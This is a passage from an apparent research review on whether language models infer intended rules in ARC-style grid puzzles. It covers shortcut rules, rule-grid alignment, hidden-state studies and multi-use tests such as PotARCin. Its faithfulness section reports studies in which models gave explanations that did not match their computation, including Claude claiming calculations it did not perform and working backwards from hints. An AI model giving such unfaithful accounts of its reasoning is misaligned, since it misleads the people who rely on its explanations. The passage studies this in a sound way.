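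The results with images partly test whether the digits in the text input lead models to unintended rules, since people and models then start from similar pictures. With images, 30% of the correct grids from o3 at medium effort with Python came without an intended rule, about the same as with text and above even the worst case for people. Among rules that fit the demonstrations, the share that were unintended averaged 27.0% across the concepts with images and 29.8% with text. If the digits were the main cause, both shares should have fallen more with images.

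However, a model with Python can convert an image back into a grid of numbers, which puts it in much the same position as with text. Without Python, o3 did not give an intended rule for 18 of the 59 grids (31%) it got right from images. That is a small sample, and o3 still had to write its answers in digits. Misreading an image can also lead a model to a rule that looks like a shortcut. The image test therefore makes it less likely that digits explain all the unintended rules, but it does not show how much they explain.

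The missing experiment would show people the grids as rows of numbers and ask them to write down the rule before getting any feedback, and to answer in numbers too. They would probably get fewer grids right, so the interesting result would be the kind of rule they state. If many of them began to sort values or look for the largest one, the number format would explain much of the difference between people and models. If they still described shapes and positions, the difference would more likely come from what people and models look for.

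## Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

The rules that models state are evidence about how they solve puzzles only if the models used those rules. A model could find its output grid one way and then describe another. As a partial check, Beger and colleagues judged whether each stated rule agreed with the output grid given with it, and they call this agreement rule-grid alignment. At medium effort with Python, alignment was above 92% for all three models, with both text and images.

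| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule agrees with grid, text | 98.1% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Rule agrees with grid, images | 97.4% | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| Intended rule but wrong grid, images | 94 | 50 | 91 |
| Largest possible number of mismatches, images | 12 | 16 | 30 |

The percentages exclude answers with a missing or badly formatted grid or an unclear rule. The last row gives the largest number of mismatches among 480 answers that is consistent with the percentages for images.

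### Wrong grids that match the intended rule

Many wrong grids given with an intended rule did not count as mismatches, even though applying the rule correctly would have produced the right grid. With images, o3 gave 94 such answers, but at most 12 of all its answers counted as mismatches. So at least 82 of the 94 either counted as aligned or were excluded because the grid was badly formatted, and only a small share of grids were badly formatted. By the same reasoning, at least 34 of Claude's 50 such answers and 61 of Gemini's 91 did not count as mismatches.

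A stated rule can count as aligned with a wrong output grid because Beger and colleagues asked only whether the rule describes the transformation visible in that grid. Suppose a model's rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes, and its grid omits only those two shapes but places the others one column too far to the left. The answer scores zero, but the rule matches the grid because the model visibly attempted what it described. A model that misreads the image and then applies its rule to the misread grid can count as aligned for the same reason.

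Alignment measures whether the model attempted the transformation it described, and judging this sometimes requires giving the model the benefit of the doubt. Claude's alignment was higher with images than with text, although its accuracy was only 7% with images and 55% with text. This may be because annotators can attribute a discrepancy to a misread image, but not when the model received the digits. One team member made each initial judgement, and the group discussed ambiguous cases. The test of agreement between annotators covered only how they sorted rules into the three classes, so it isn't clear how reliable the alignment figures are.

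The figures are easier to interpret for correct grids. Given the puzzles as text, o3 produced 99 correct grids with a correct-unintended or incorrect rule, and at most nine of its answers did not match the stated rule. The stated rule therefore accounts for the grid in at least 90 of those cases, so the unintended and incorrect rules are not just careless descriptions with little connection to the answer.

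### Why agreement doesn't show cause

A stated rule that agrees with the model's grid may not have produced it. The model could have inferred the rule and applied it, or it could have worked out the grid some other way and then composed a rule to fit. Even though the reply gives the rule first, the model could have settled on the grid while reasoning, before it wrote the rule.

A correct grid is especially weak evidence of which rule the model used, because every rule that works on the test grid produces the same answer. In the middle-colour puzzle, for example, both the intended and the unintended rule produced the correct grid.

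An unusual wrong grid is better evidence of the rule a model used. Suppose the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes, but the model says to remove the two smallest. If its grid lacks exactly the two smallest, the model is unlikely to have solved the puzzle in the intended way and merely described it badly. But the same wrong grid can fit several rules. In one example from LeGris and colleagues, two different edits to a program reproduced the same participant's wrong grid. One replaced "the least common colour" with a fixed colour, and the other also changed how the program selects objects.

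A program can also reproduce a solver's grid without capturing the rule the solver had in mind. For about 77% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, the program gave the wrong output for every demonstration. Some of these people may have used a rule that contradicted every demonstration. Others may have had a better rule but made a slip on the test grid, which the program encodes as if it were a rule. The researchers caution that their programs don't describe how people arrive at a rule, and suggest that recording people as they think aloud could help.

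When a model with access to Python computes its output grid by running a program, the code is a more direct record of how it produced the grid than the rule it states. Comparing the code with the stated rule would be a stricter test than comparing the rule with the grid, although it wouldn't explain how the model came to write the code.

### Explanations that differ from the computation

Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies this definition to the reasoning that models write out before answering.

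Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an explanation that fits a model's answer but not its computation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit, which combine to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

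This explanation would pass a test like rule-grid alignment, because carrying the 1 does give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. Something similar could happen with grid puzzles. Counts of intended rules could be too high if a model used a shortcut but wrote "remove the top and bottom shapes", or too low if it located the middle of a strip but described its choice with an odd formula about frequencies.

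The comparison is limited because the model did the sum without written steps, whereas a reasoning model can write out candidate rules and try them on the demonstrations before it answers. Its final rule may well be one it tested this way.

Written steps can also be misleading. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. For an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step both in Claude's explanation and inside the model.

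Tracing of this kind is hard to apply to ARC. Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An ARC puzzle can contain hundreds or thousands of digits, and a reasoning model adds long reasoning text.

Most researchers therefore test faithfulness using only a model's outputs. They may plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it, or check whether the model justifies the same answer to two questions when that answer can't be right for both. They may also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models can still reach the right answer after such changes, which suggests that the answer did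 not depend entirely on the written steps. It also cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Rule-grid alignment has the same limitation, and it involves no intervention such as planting a hint or inserting a mistake.

Reasoning models seem to do better on these tests than earlier models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which used standard benchmarks without planted hints, found that their written reasoning was generally more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but the study used only one type of hint and one benchmark. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning text may be more faithful than its visible output. This matters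 for ConceptARC because Beger and colleagues judged rules from the visible reply, not the reasoning before it.

Researchers could try a similar intervention with ARC puzzles. After a model writes the rule "remove the top and bottom shapes", they could change it to "remove the two smallest shapes" before the model produces its grid. If the model then removes different shapes, its grid depends on the written rule. If the grid stays the same, the model had probably settled on it earlier. Beger and colleagues compared only finished rules with finished grids.

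### Stating a rule and acting on it

If models use the rules they state, those that state better rules should also act more successfully. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, their set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, but the player has to infer this from accounts of earlier journeys.

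The researchers asked six models to state the rule for each of eight types of task, and one of the six, Qwen3.5-27B, scored all the statements, including its own, from 0 to 2. They also had the models play, and multiplied the share of games won by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (n / t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts needed to try every possibility and t is the number the player used. If there are nine possibilities, a player who succeeds on the first attempt gets 1, one who succeeds on the third gets 0.25, and one who needs all nine gets 0. This gives little credit for trial and error.

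Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean they ranked the combinations in the same order and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 for tasks about choosing an item and 0.36 for tasks about which steps to take, though the 0.36 could be due to chance.

For people, the correlation was 0.85. Those who identified the rule usually acted efficiently, and those who missed it generally did not. But only seven people took part, and they were tested on one version of each type of task, compared with 20 for the models. Zheng and colleagues describe the human results as indicative rather than definitive. The models' lower correlation of 0.54 is a reason to suspect that their statements and actions are less closely connected than people's, but the comparison is not precise.

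Some models, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Flash, acted well even though their stated rules scored close to zero. They also did better than people with similarly poor rules. Zheng and colleagues found that copying could explain part of this success. If the accounts mention three weapons and one is right, a player who picks among them at random succeeds a third of the time, but only a sixth of the time if the accounts mention six. On one type of task, performance rose and then fell in roughly this way as the researchers added accounts, even though the additional accounts made the rule easier to infer.

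On four of the eight types of task, the results looked more like real inference. The two models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, improved until the accounts contained just enough information to determine the rule. Doubling the number of accounts after that brought no improvement. This is evidence that the models' actions depended on information about the rule, though not necessarily that they used the rule as they stated it.

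The correlation has a similar weakness. It compares each model's averages on each type of task, so it could arise simply because stronger models are better at both stating rules and playing. The researchers also asked for the rule separately from the game. A low score for stating the rule could mean that the model never had it, or that the model could use the rule but not put it into words.

### What hidden states reveal about puzzles

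Another approach is to examine the model's internal states. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. Mondorf and colleagues studied these states in open-weight models, using the 1,600 puzzles they had generated for ConceptARC's 16 concepts.

The researchers gave a model three demonstrations and recorded its hidden state at the closing bracket of the last output grid. By that point the model has read everything it needs to infer the rule but has not started to write. Each puzzle's program can generate new demonstrations, so they repeated this with eight sets of three and averaged the states. They then subtracted the average over all puzzles, which removes what the puzzles have in common.

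The generator builds each puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout is the arrangement of the input, the selector determines which objects the rule applies to, and the action is what happens to them. For example, if the solver must colour everything inside a rectangle green, the layout is a hollow rectangle with small objects around and inside it, the selector is "inside", and the action is recolouring.

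Mondorf and colleagues calculated a separation probability to see which of these properties the hidden states reflect. They took a reference puzzle, a second puzzle with the same label and a third with a different one, and checked whether the second was closer to the reference than the third was. If the label is the action, the reference might involve recolouring objects inside a rectangle, the second recolouring objects above a line, and the third moving objects inside a rectangle. They measured closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and not on their magnitude.

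The separation probability is the share of comparisons in which the puzzle with the same label is closer, counting ties as half. The researchers averaged within each label and then across labels, so that common labels wouldn't dominate. If the hidden states were unrelated to the label, the probability would be 0.5.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 39, where separation by action was highest, and for VARC, a small image model the researchers trained from scratch on the same puzzles.

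| Shared label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's early layers, layout had the strongest influence. Separation by action started at 61.6%, rose to its peak at layer 39 and was still 70.5% at the last layer. Three other language models followed a similar pattern, with peaks between 68% and 70%.

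### Similar actions or similar pictures

Puzzles with the same action may simply look alike. For example, if the rule removes objects, the output is always emptier than the input. Mondorf and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only comparisons in which the second and third puzzles had the same type of layout and were similar in grid size, colour proportions and number of changed cells. When they kept only the most similar quarter of pairs, peak separation by action fell by only 1.8 points, to 71.6%.

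They also tried to separate the actions without a model, using 132 visual features such as the number of objects and their average size. These features achieved 60.0% on the same comparisons, so the model's hidden states contain information about the action that the features don't capture. A richer list might do better, since the action is by definition visible in the difference between input and output. But a system that extracts "everything moved" from many different grids has already done part of what the puzzles are meant to test.

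VARC's results suggest the same organisation in more detail. For each puzzle, VARC learns a list of 512 numbers, called a task embedding, which is meant to encode the rule. In a plot of these embeddings, puzzles that enlarge objects by adding cells around their edges formed one cluster, although they came from different concepts. Within that cluster, puzzles that enlarge objects inside a region lay apart from those that enlarge objects outside it. Puzzles that shrink objects formed another cluster far away.

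This is good evidence that models represent operations such as recolouring, moving and removing in ways that are shared across quite different puzzles. The evidence is weaker for the concepts ConceptARC was designed around. Eight of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are actions, so some of the separation by concept may come from the action. When Mondorf and colleagues analysed only those eight, the figures for concept and action closely matched.

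The low figure for selectors also matters for unintended rules, because many of these have the right action but the wrong selector. Gemini's rule for the "top and bottom" puzzle correctly removes two shapes but chooses them by size. A model could represent "remove" clearly and still use such a shortcut. However, the selector labels are broad and a puzzle can have more than one, so the low figure may be partly due to the labels.

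None of this directly tests whether models state the rules they used. Mondorf and colleagues didn't compare hidden states with rules that the models wrote, and they studied different language models from the ones whose rules Beger and colleagues judged. They also recorded the states before the models began to reason, and a model's interpretation of a puzzle may change over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

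### Whether models use these representations

Mondorf and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say they have not shown that models rely on the representations. A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

There is good evidence of such a separation for relations between words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four language models examples of relations such as opposites, in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They looked for two kinds of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They identified heads that drive the answer by copying each head's activity into a run with scrambled examples and measuring how much more likely the right answer became. They identified heads that represent the relation by checking whose activity was similar whenever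 the relation was the same, even if the format differed.

In each model, the top 20 heads of one kind and the top 20 of the other had between zero and four heads in common. A search for clusters by meaning, which is close to what Mondorf and colleagues did, would therefore have missed most of the components with the largest effect on the answer. An earlier study by the same group, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that the representation of a relation could be correct even when the model's answer was wrong.

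The heads that represent the relation still affected the model's output. When Opiełka and colleagues added these heads' activity to a model that was about to translate "salty" into French, the probability of the English opposite "sweet" rose by 35 to 54 points, depending on the format the activity came from. Adding activity from the heads that drive the answer raised that probability by 56 points when the activity came from English examples, but activity from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model more likely to produce an opening bracket.

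A similar concern applies to VARC on grid puzzles. For a new puzzle, its usual procedure adjusts both the task embedding, which is supposed to hold the rule, and the rest of the model to fit the demonstrations. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that fixing the embedding at random values or at zero barely lowered performance. The rest of the model, with about 18 million adjustable parameters, could learn the puzzle without using the embedding.

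Deliège and colleagues then kept the rest of the model fixed and adjusted only the embedding, which makes up less than 0.01% of the parameters. VARC solved 13% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks on its first attempt this way, compared with 49.5% when the researchers also adjusted the rest of the model. For the 13%, the embedding must have carried the information that distinguished one puzzle from another, because nothing else had changed. Some of these tasks closely resemble the training tasks, so the embedding may often have selected a rule the model had already learned instead of encoding a new one.

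Mondorf and colleagues used VARC differently, which makes it more likely that the embeddings mattered. They didn't adjust the model for each test grid, and gave it only the input and the learned embedding. Unless the input revealed which puzzle it came from, the embedding was the only information VARC had about which rule to use. This argument doesn't apply to language models, which can attend to the demonstrations at any time.

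The missing test for language models is to change the internal representation of the rule and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic ran this kind of test on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model must have been using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

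*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a related method to the reasoning model QwQ-32B, using planning problems that disguised the names of the actions. As the model reasoned, its representations of these actions came to depend less on the names and more on what the actions did. Inserting representations from late in the reasoning into an earlier stage improved accuracy, and did so more when they were matched to the right actions than when they were shuffled. This suggests that the model uses these representations, and that measuring only once, before the reasoning starts, could miss the important ones.

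For ARC, Mondorf and colleagues propose shifting the model's representation of a puzzle towards a particular cluster. For a recolouring puzzle, researchers could subtract the average state for recolouring puzzles and add the average for puzzles about moving objects. If the model then moved the objects instead of recolouring them, this would show that the representation helps determine the model's answer. A random change of the same size should not have this effect, and the result should hold for several test grids.

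The same experiment could also test faithfulness if the model were asked to state its rule. If the stated rule and the grid both switched from recolouring to moving, they would probably depend on the same internal representation. If the grid changed but the model still wrote "recolour the objects", the explanation would have depended on something else. To find out whether a model uses "top and bottom" or only the sizes of the shapes, researchers would have to run the same experiment on selectors, the part of the rule that the hidden states separate least well.

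## Testing an inferred rule on further grids and in other uses

Researchers can also test a model's rule without reading its explanation or examining its internal states. They can give the model more grids that follow the puzzle's intended rule, since an accidental pattern will probably fail on some of them. Or they can ask the model to use its rule in another way, such as judging whether somebody else's output is right.

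### What extra test grids can detect

Suppose an unintended rule gives the same output as the intended one on a fraction *a* of all valid grids. If researchers draw *k* test grids independently, the unintended rule gets all of them right with probability *aᵏ*.

| Share of grids on which the rules agree | 1 test grid | 3 test grids | 10 test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
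| 0.95 | 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rule with an agreement of 0.8 passes ARC's usual single test grid four times out of five, ConceptARC's three test grids about half the time, and ten grids only about one time in nine.

The calculation assumes that the test grids are independent, which is doubtful when one designer draws them all by hand. For example, the density rule for overlapping shapes worked on all three test grids in its puzzle. If every test grid has the feature that makes a shortcut work, the agreement is effectively 1, and adding more such grids doesn't help detect the shortcut.

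A solver can use the intended rule and still get a grid wrong. If it slips on one grid in 20, it will get ten out of ten only 60% of the time. Ten correct grids are good evidence that the solver's rule is close to the intended one, but eight out of ten could come from a shortcut or from careless use of the intended rule.

### Ten test grids per puzzle

Mondorf and colleagues generated ConceptARC-100, a dataset of 1,600 puzzles covering ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The researchers ran eight open-weight reasoning models on the dataset three times each.

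The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong. With one test grid per puzzle, it would have received credit for about 63% of the puzzles, but it could solve all ten grids in little more than a third of those.

If Qwen had the same 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes therefore cluster by puzzle, as one would expect if it had found a good rule for some puzzles and not for others, though in many puzzles it solved some grids and failed the rest.

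We can't tell from these scores why Qwen was inconsistent. It answered each test grid separately, so it had to infer the rule ten times. It may have used one unintended rule throughout, used different rules for different grids, or used the right rule but made occasional mistakes applying it. Switching between rules is plausible, because the rules o3 stated for a puzzle fell into the same class on all three passes only about half the time.

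Another possible explanation is that some puzzles had no clear answer. Mondorf and colleagues had a reviewer check every puzzle, and they corrected the 6.2% that the reviewer rejected because the rule was inconsistent or the demonstrations left it ambiguous. A second audit found 99.75% of the puzzles valid, and the researchers revised the remaining four.

They also found that in 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. This shows that current models can find the expected answers in those puzzles, even though Qwen solved all ten grids in only a third as many puzzles. In the other 31%, there was at least one grid that no model solved, and that grid may have been hard or unfair. The reviewers saw both the demonstrations and the test examples, and a rule can look obvious once the answers are visible. Scores from people who solved the puzzles without seeing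 the answers would be a better check.

### Old and new puzzles about the same concept

Mondorf and colleagues also tested the models on the original ConceptARC. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on both sets of puzzles for five of the concepts.

| Concept | Original ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Top and bottom in 3D | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Order | 73.3% | 40.3% |
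| Same and different | 95.6% | 36.3% |
| Count | 91.1% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 16 concepts | 86.7% | 63.5% |

The researchers judged the new puzzles to be easier than the old ones, or at least no harder, so the lower scores surprised them. The old puzzles have been public since 2023, and the models may have been trained on them.

The new puzzles also require a different kind of answer, which could matter. The answer to an original "count" puzzle is usually a separate bar, but in the new puzzles the solver has to draw the count as coloured bars or stripes on top of the input grid. Mondorf and colleagues think this may be less familiar to the models. Either way, a score of 91% on the old "count" puzzles is a poor guide to how well Qwen will do on other puzzles that involve counting.

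### More demonstrations

The researchers also gave the same ten grids per puzzle to VARC, the small image model they had trained on the demonstrations. They suspected that three demonstrations were too few for it to learn the full rule, so they generated 24 per puzzle and retrained it.

| | Correct grids | Puzzles with all ten grids correct | Share of correct grids that belong to such puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
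| VARC, 3 demonstrations | 17.6% | 2% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 3 demonstrations | 63.5% | 23.2% | 37% |
| VARC, 24 demonstrations | 77.4% | 58.3% | 75% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how close each model comes to solving a puzzle either completely or not at all. With 24 demonstrations, VARC came much closer than Qwen did.

One possible reason is that fewer accidental patterns fit all the demonstrations when there are more of them. By the same formula used for test grids, a particular unintended rule that agrees with the intended one on 80% of grids has a 51% chance of fitting three demonstrations but only a 0.5% chance of fitting 24.

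However, the second training run also gave VARC eight times as much practice with grids in general (38,400 pairs instead of 4,800). The experiment can't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of more evidence about each rule. It also doesn't show that VARC is better than Qwen at inferring rules, because Qwen had only three demonstrations. Giving Qwen all 24 would show how much of its inconsistency comes from a lack of evidence.

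### Programs that make and check grids

Researchers test rules on hundreds of grids using two kinds of program for each puzzle. A generator makes new valid input-output pairs, and a verifier computes the right output for any valid input. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents both for all 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, in a collection known as RE-ARC.

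Hodel wanted each generator to cover as many valid grids as was reasonable. If all the demonstrations shared a size, colours or number of objects that the rule didn't seem to require, he let that feature vary. He kept a pair only if the verifier, given the input, produced the generator's output.

Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, took the opposite approach for the same 400 tasks. His generators are "mimetic", meaning they keep the constraints and general character of the original examples. Each one can reproduce the original pairs exactly with the right settings, which guards against a generator that covers only part of the puzzle.

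A contest to write the shortest possible program for each ARC task used Moffitt's generators to test entries. If the organisers had checked only the original pairs, contestants could have stored the answers in compressed form without implementing any rule. Such a program is an extreme case of an unintended rule, since it fits every known example and fails on almost anything else. The organisers therefore ran each entry on hundreds of new pairs per task, about 100,000 in total.

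### Potemkin understanding

A rule that works on many new grids may still be hard for a model to use in other ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues developed a framework for testing this with ordinary concepts such as "haiku" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They started from the fact that an exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. Passing it is still good evidence that a person understands it, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways.

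In their framework, an interpretation f labels each use of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on every question. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

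The usual ARC test in effect treats a correct test grid as evidence that the solver found the intended rule, and this evidence seems to be more reliable for people than for models. On ConceptARC, when their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule more often than o3 did.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

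The models' "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, but the researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1.

According to the paper, only the classification figures were doubled, so the error rates for generating and editing were about 40%. In the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objected to this scaling and halved all three figures, including the two that had not been doubled.

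The critic's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may be a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. They did try a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and correct answers to several classification questions, but it predicted further success only slightly better.

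The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The framework has been more durable, partly because grid puzzles avoid one of its problems, which is that a model can recite a definition, such as that of a haiku, from a textbook. The model has to work out the rule of a new puzzle from the demonstrations.

### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin, whose name combines "Potemkin" and "ARC", applies this approach to the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues used Moffitt's generators, after adjusting 110 of them. For verifiers, they used Hodel's programs and three top entries from the programming contest. They kept a verifier only if it gave the right output for every original pair, as well as for about 250 stored ARC-GEN pairs and 50 newly generated ones. Six tasks had no valid verifier, so they wrote verifiers for those tasks themselves.

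For each task, a model gets the usual demonstrations and must use the rule in five ways, each in a new conversation:

1. **Program.** The model writes a Python program that carries out the rule. The researchers run it on the original pairs and about 300 others.
2. **Classification.** The model sees five new pairs and decides whether each one follows the rule. It has to get all five right.
3. **Generation.** The model invents a new pair. The researchers run the verifier on its input and check whether the result matches its output.
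4. **Repair.** The model gets a corrupted pair and has to make it valid without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
5. **Inversion.** The model sees only an output grid and must supply an input that would produce it.

For example, if the rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes, inverting it means adding one shape above all the others and one below. Many inputs would be correct, and the verifier accepts any of them.

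For classification, the researchers mixed valid pairs with five kinds of invalid ones. Some used wrong grids that people had drawn in the *H-ARC* study, and others used outputs from different examples of the same puzzle. The researchers also deleted a step from verifiers and used the resulting outputs, took pairs from puzzles with similar rules, and changed the colour of a small patch in valid pairs. They checked that each invalid pair violated the intended rule.

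| Type of pair | Share of the mixture | GPT-5.4 errors | Claude Opus 4.6 errors | MiniMax M2.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 25.0% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong grid drawn by a person | 23.5% | 8.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Output from another example | 21.5% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 18.1% |
| Output from a damaged verifier | 13.0% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 26.6% |
| Pair from a similar puzzle | 10.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 40.4% |
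| Recoloured patch | 6.7% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro were worst at detecting mistakes made by people. Such mistakes often result from applying a related but wrong rule, so they look more plausible than a random change. But some could come from a different rule that also fits the demonstrations. A model that accepts one of these answers hasn't followed the designer's rule, but its reasoning may still be sound. Beger and colleagues caution that classification tests only whether a model follows the intended rule.

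### Results on ARC-AGI-1

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed, averaged over two runs. The second-to-last column shows the share of tasks on which a model passed all five uses. The last column shows the share expected if success on each use were independent of success on the others.

| | Output grid | Program | Classify | Generate | Repair | Invert | All five | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
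| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

Every model passed all five uses much less often than it produced the right output grid, by 25 to 52 points. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini and Claude were nearly level on output grids but 21 points apart on all five uses. Kimi had the lowest accuracy on output grids, yet it passed all five uses about as often as Claude and nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

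Kimi, oddly, did better at inverting a rule (86%) than at applying it in the normal direction (63%), so something other than a poor grasp of the rules may have lowered its output-grid score. Inversion is also a lenient test, since it requires only one valid pair, and the researchers observed that models often chose the simplest possible example.

Writing a program was the hardest or second-hardest use for all five models. In 84% of the failures, the program ran but returned at least one wrong grid. Beger and colleagues count these failures as wrong rules, though some could be programming mistakes by a model that had the right rule.

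### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Part of the drop would occur even if the models understood the rules equally well in every use, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. For GPT-5.4, the expected rate without any connection between the uses is

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 0.340, or 34.0%.

GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 46.6% of the tasks. The rate would have been 34.0% if its successes on the five uses were independent, so they tended to fall on the same tasks. This is unsurprising, since some tasks are easier than others. If its successes had overlapped as much as possible, the rate would have been 73.6%, the score on its weakest use. The observed rate is about a third of the way from 34.0% to 73.6%.

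The same arithmetic applies to repeating a single test. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 84.2% chance of getting each of five output grids right, it would get all five right 42% of the time. A low rate of success on all five uses of a rule therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can apply the rule in one way but not in another.

Beger and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. They found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials when they tested each use once, compared with 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures. Without the generation test, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so the evidence that variety exposes more failures depends heavily on that use.

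GPT-5.4's success was also unstable. It passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks were passed in both. In another experiment, the researchers gave it ten new sets of tests for each of 20 tasks it had passed. It failed at least one set for 15 of the 20 tasks. Some decline was likely, since the researchers had chosen tasks it had just passed, perhaps partly by luck.

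Its programs were much more stable. The researchers ran the original programs for these tasks on up to 10,000 additional pairs, and none that had passed later failed. This fits the aᵏ formula, since 300 independent grids would expose 95% of rules that disagree with the intended one on 1% of generated grids, so more grids from the same generator add little once a program has passed that many.

### Programs that disagree with other answers

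Because the models wrote their rules as programs, Beger and colleagues could check whether the models' other answers followed those rules. The researchers considered only programs that worked on the demonstrations and the original test grid, and compared them with the models' answers in classification, generation and inversion tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, the programs agreed with 99.1% of a model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones.

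The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly formalised. The contrast between the two percentages is less informative than it looks, because a program that is right about every pair would agree with 100% of the correct answers and 0% of the wrong ones. The more informative finding is that a model can write a good program for a puzzle and still make mistakes on the same puzzle elsewhere.

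Such mistakes were a minority. The table pools the five models, using the counts that Beger and colleagues report.

| Given a program that works on the original pairs | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that agree with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7% | 5% |
| Generation | 16% | 37% |
| Inversion | 10% | 52% |

In about half of the inversion mistakes, the program and the answer agreed with each other but not with the verifier. The program may have contained an unintended rule that happened to fit the original pairs, and the model may have used the same rule when it inverted the output. Or the model may have supplied an unusual input on which two reasonable versions of the rule differ.

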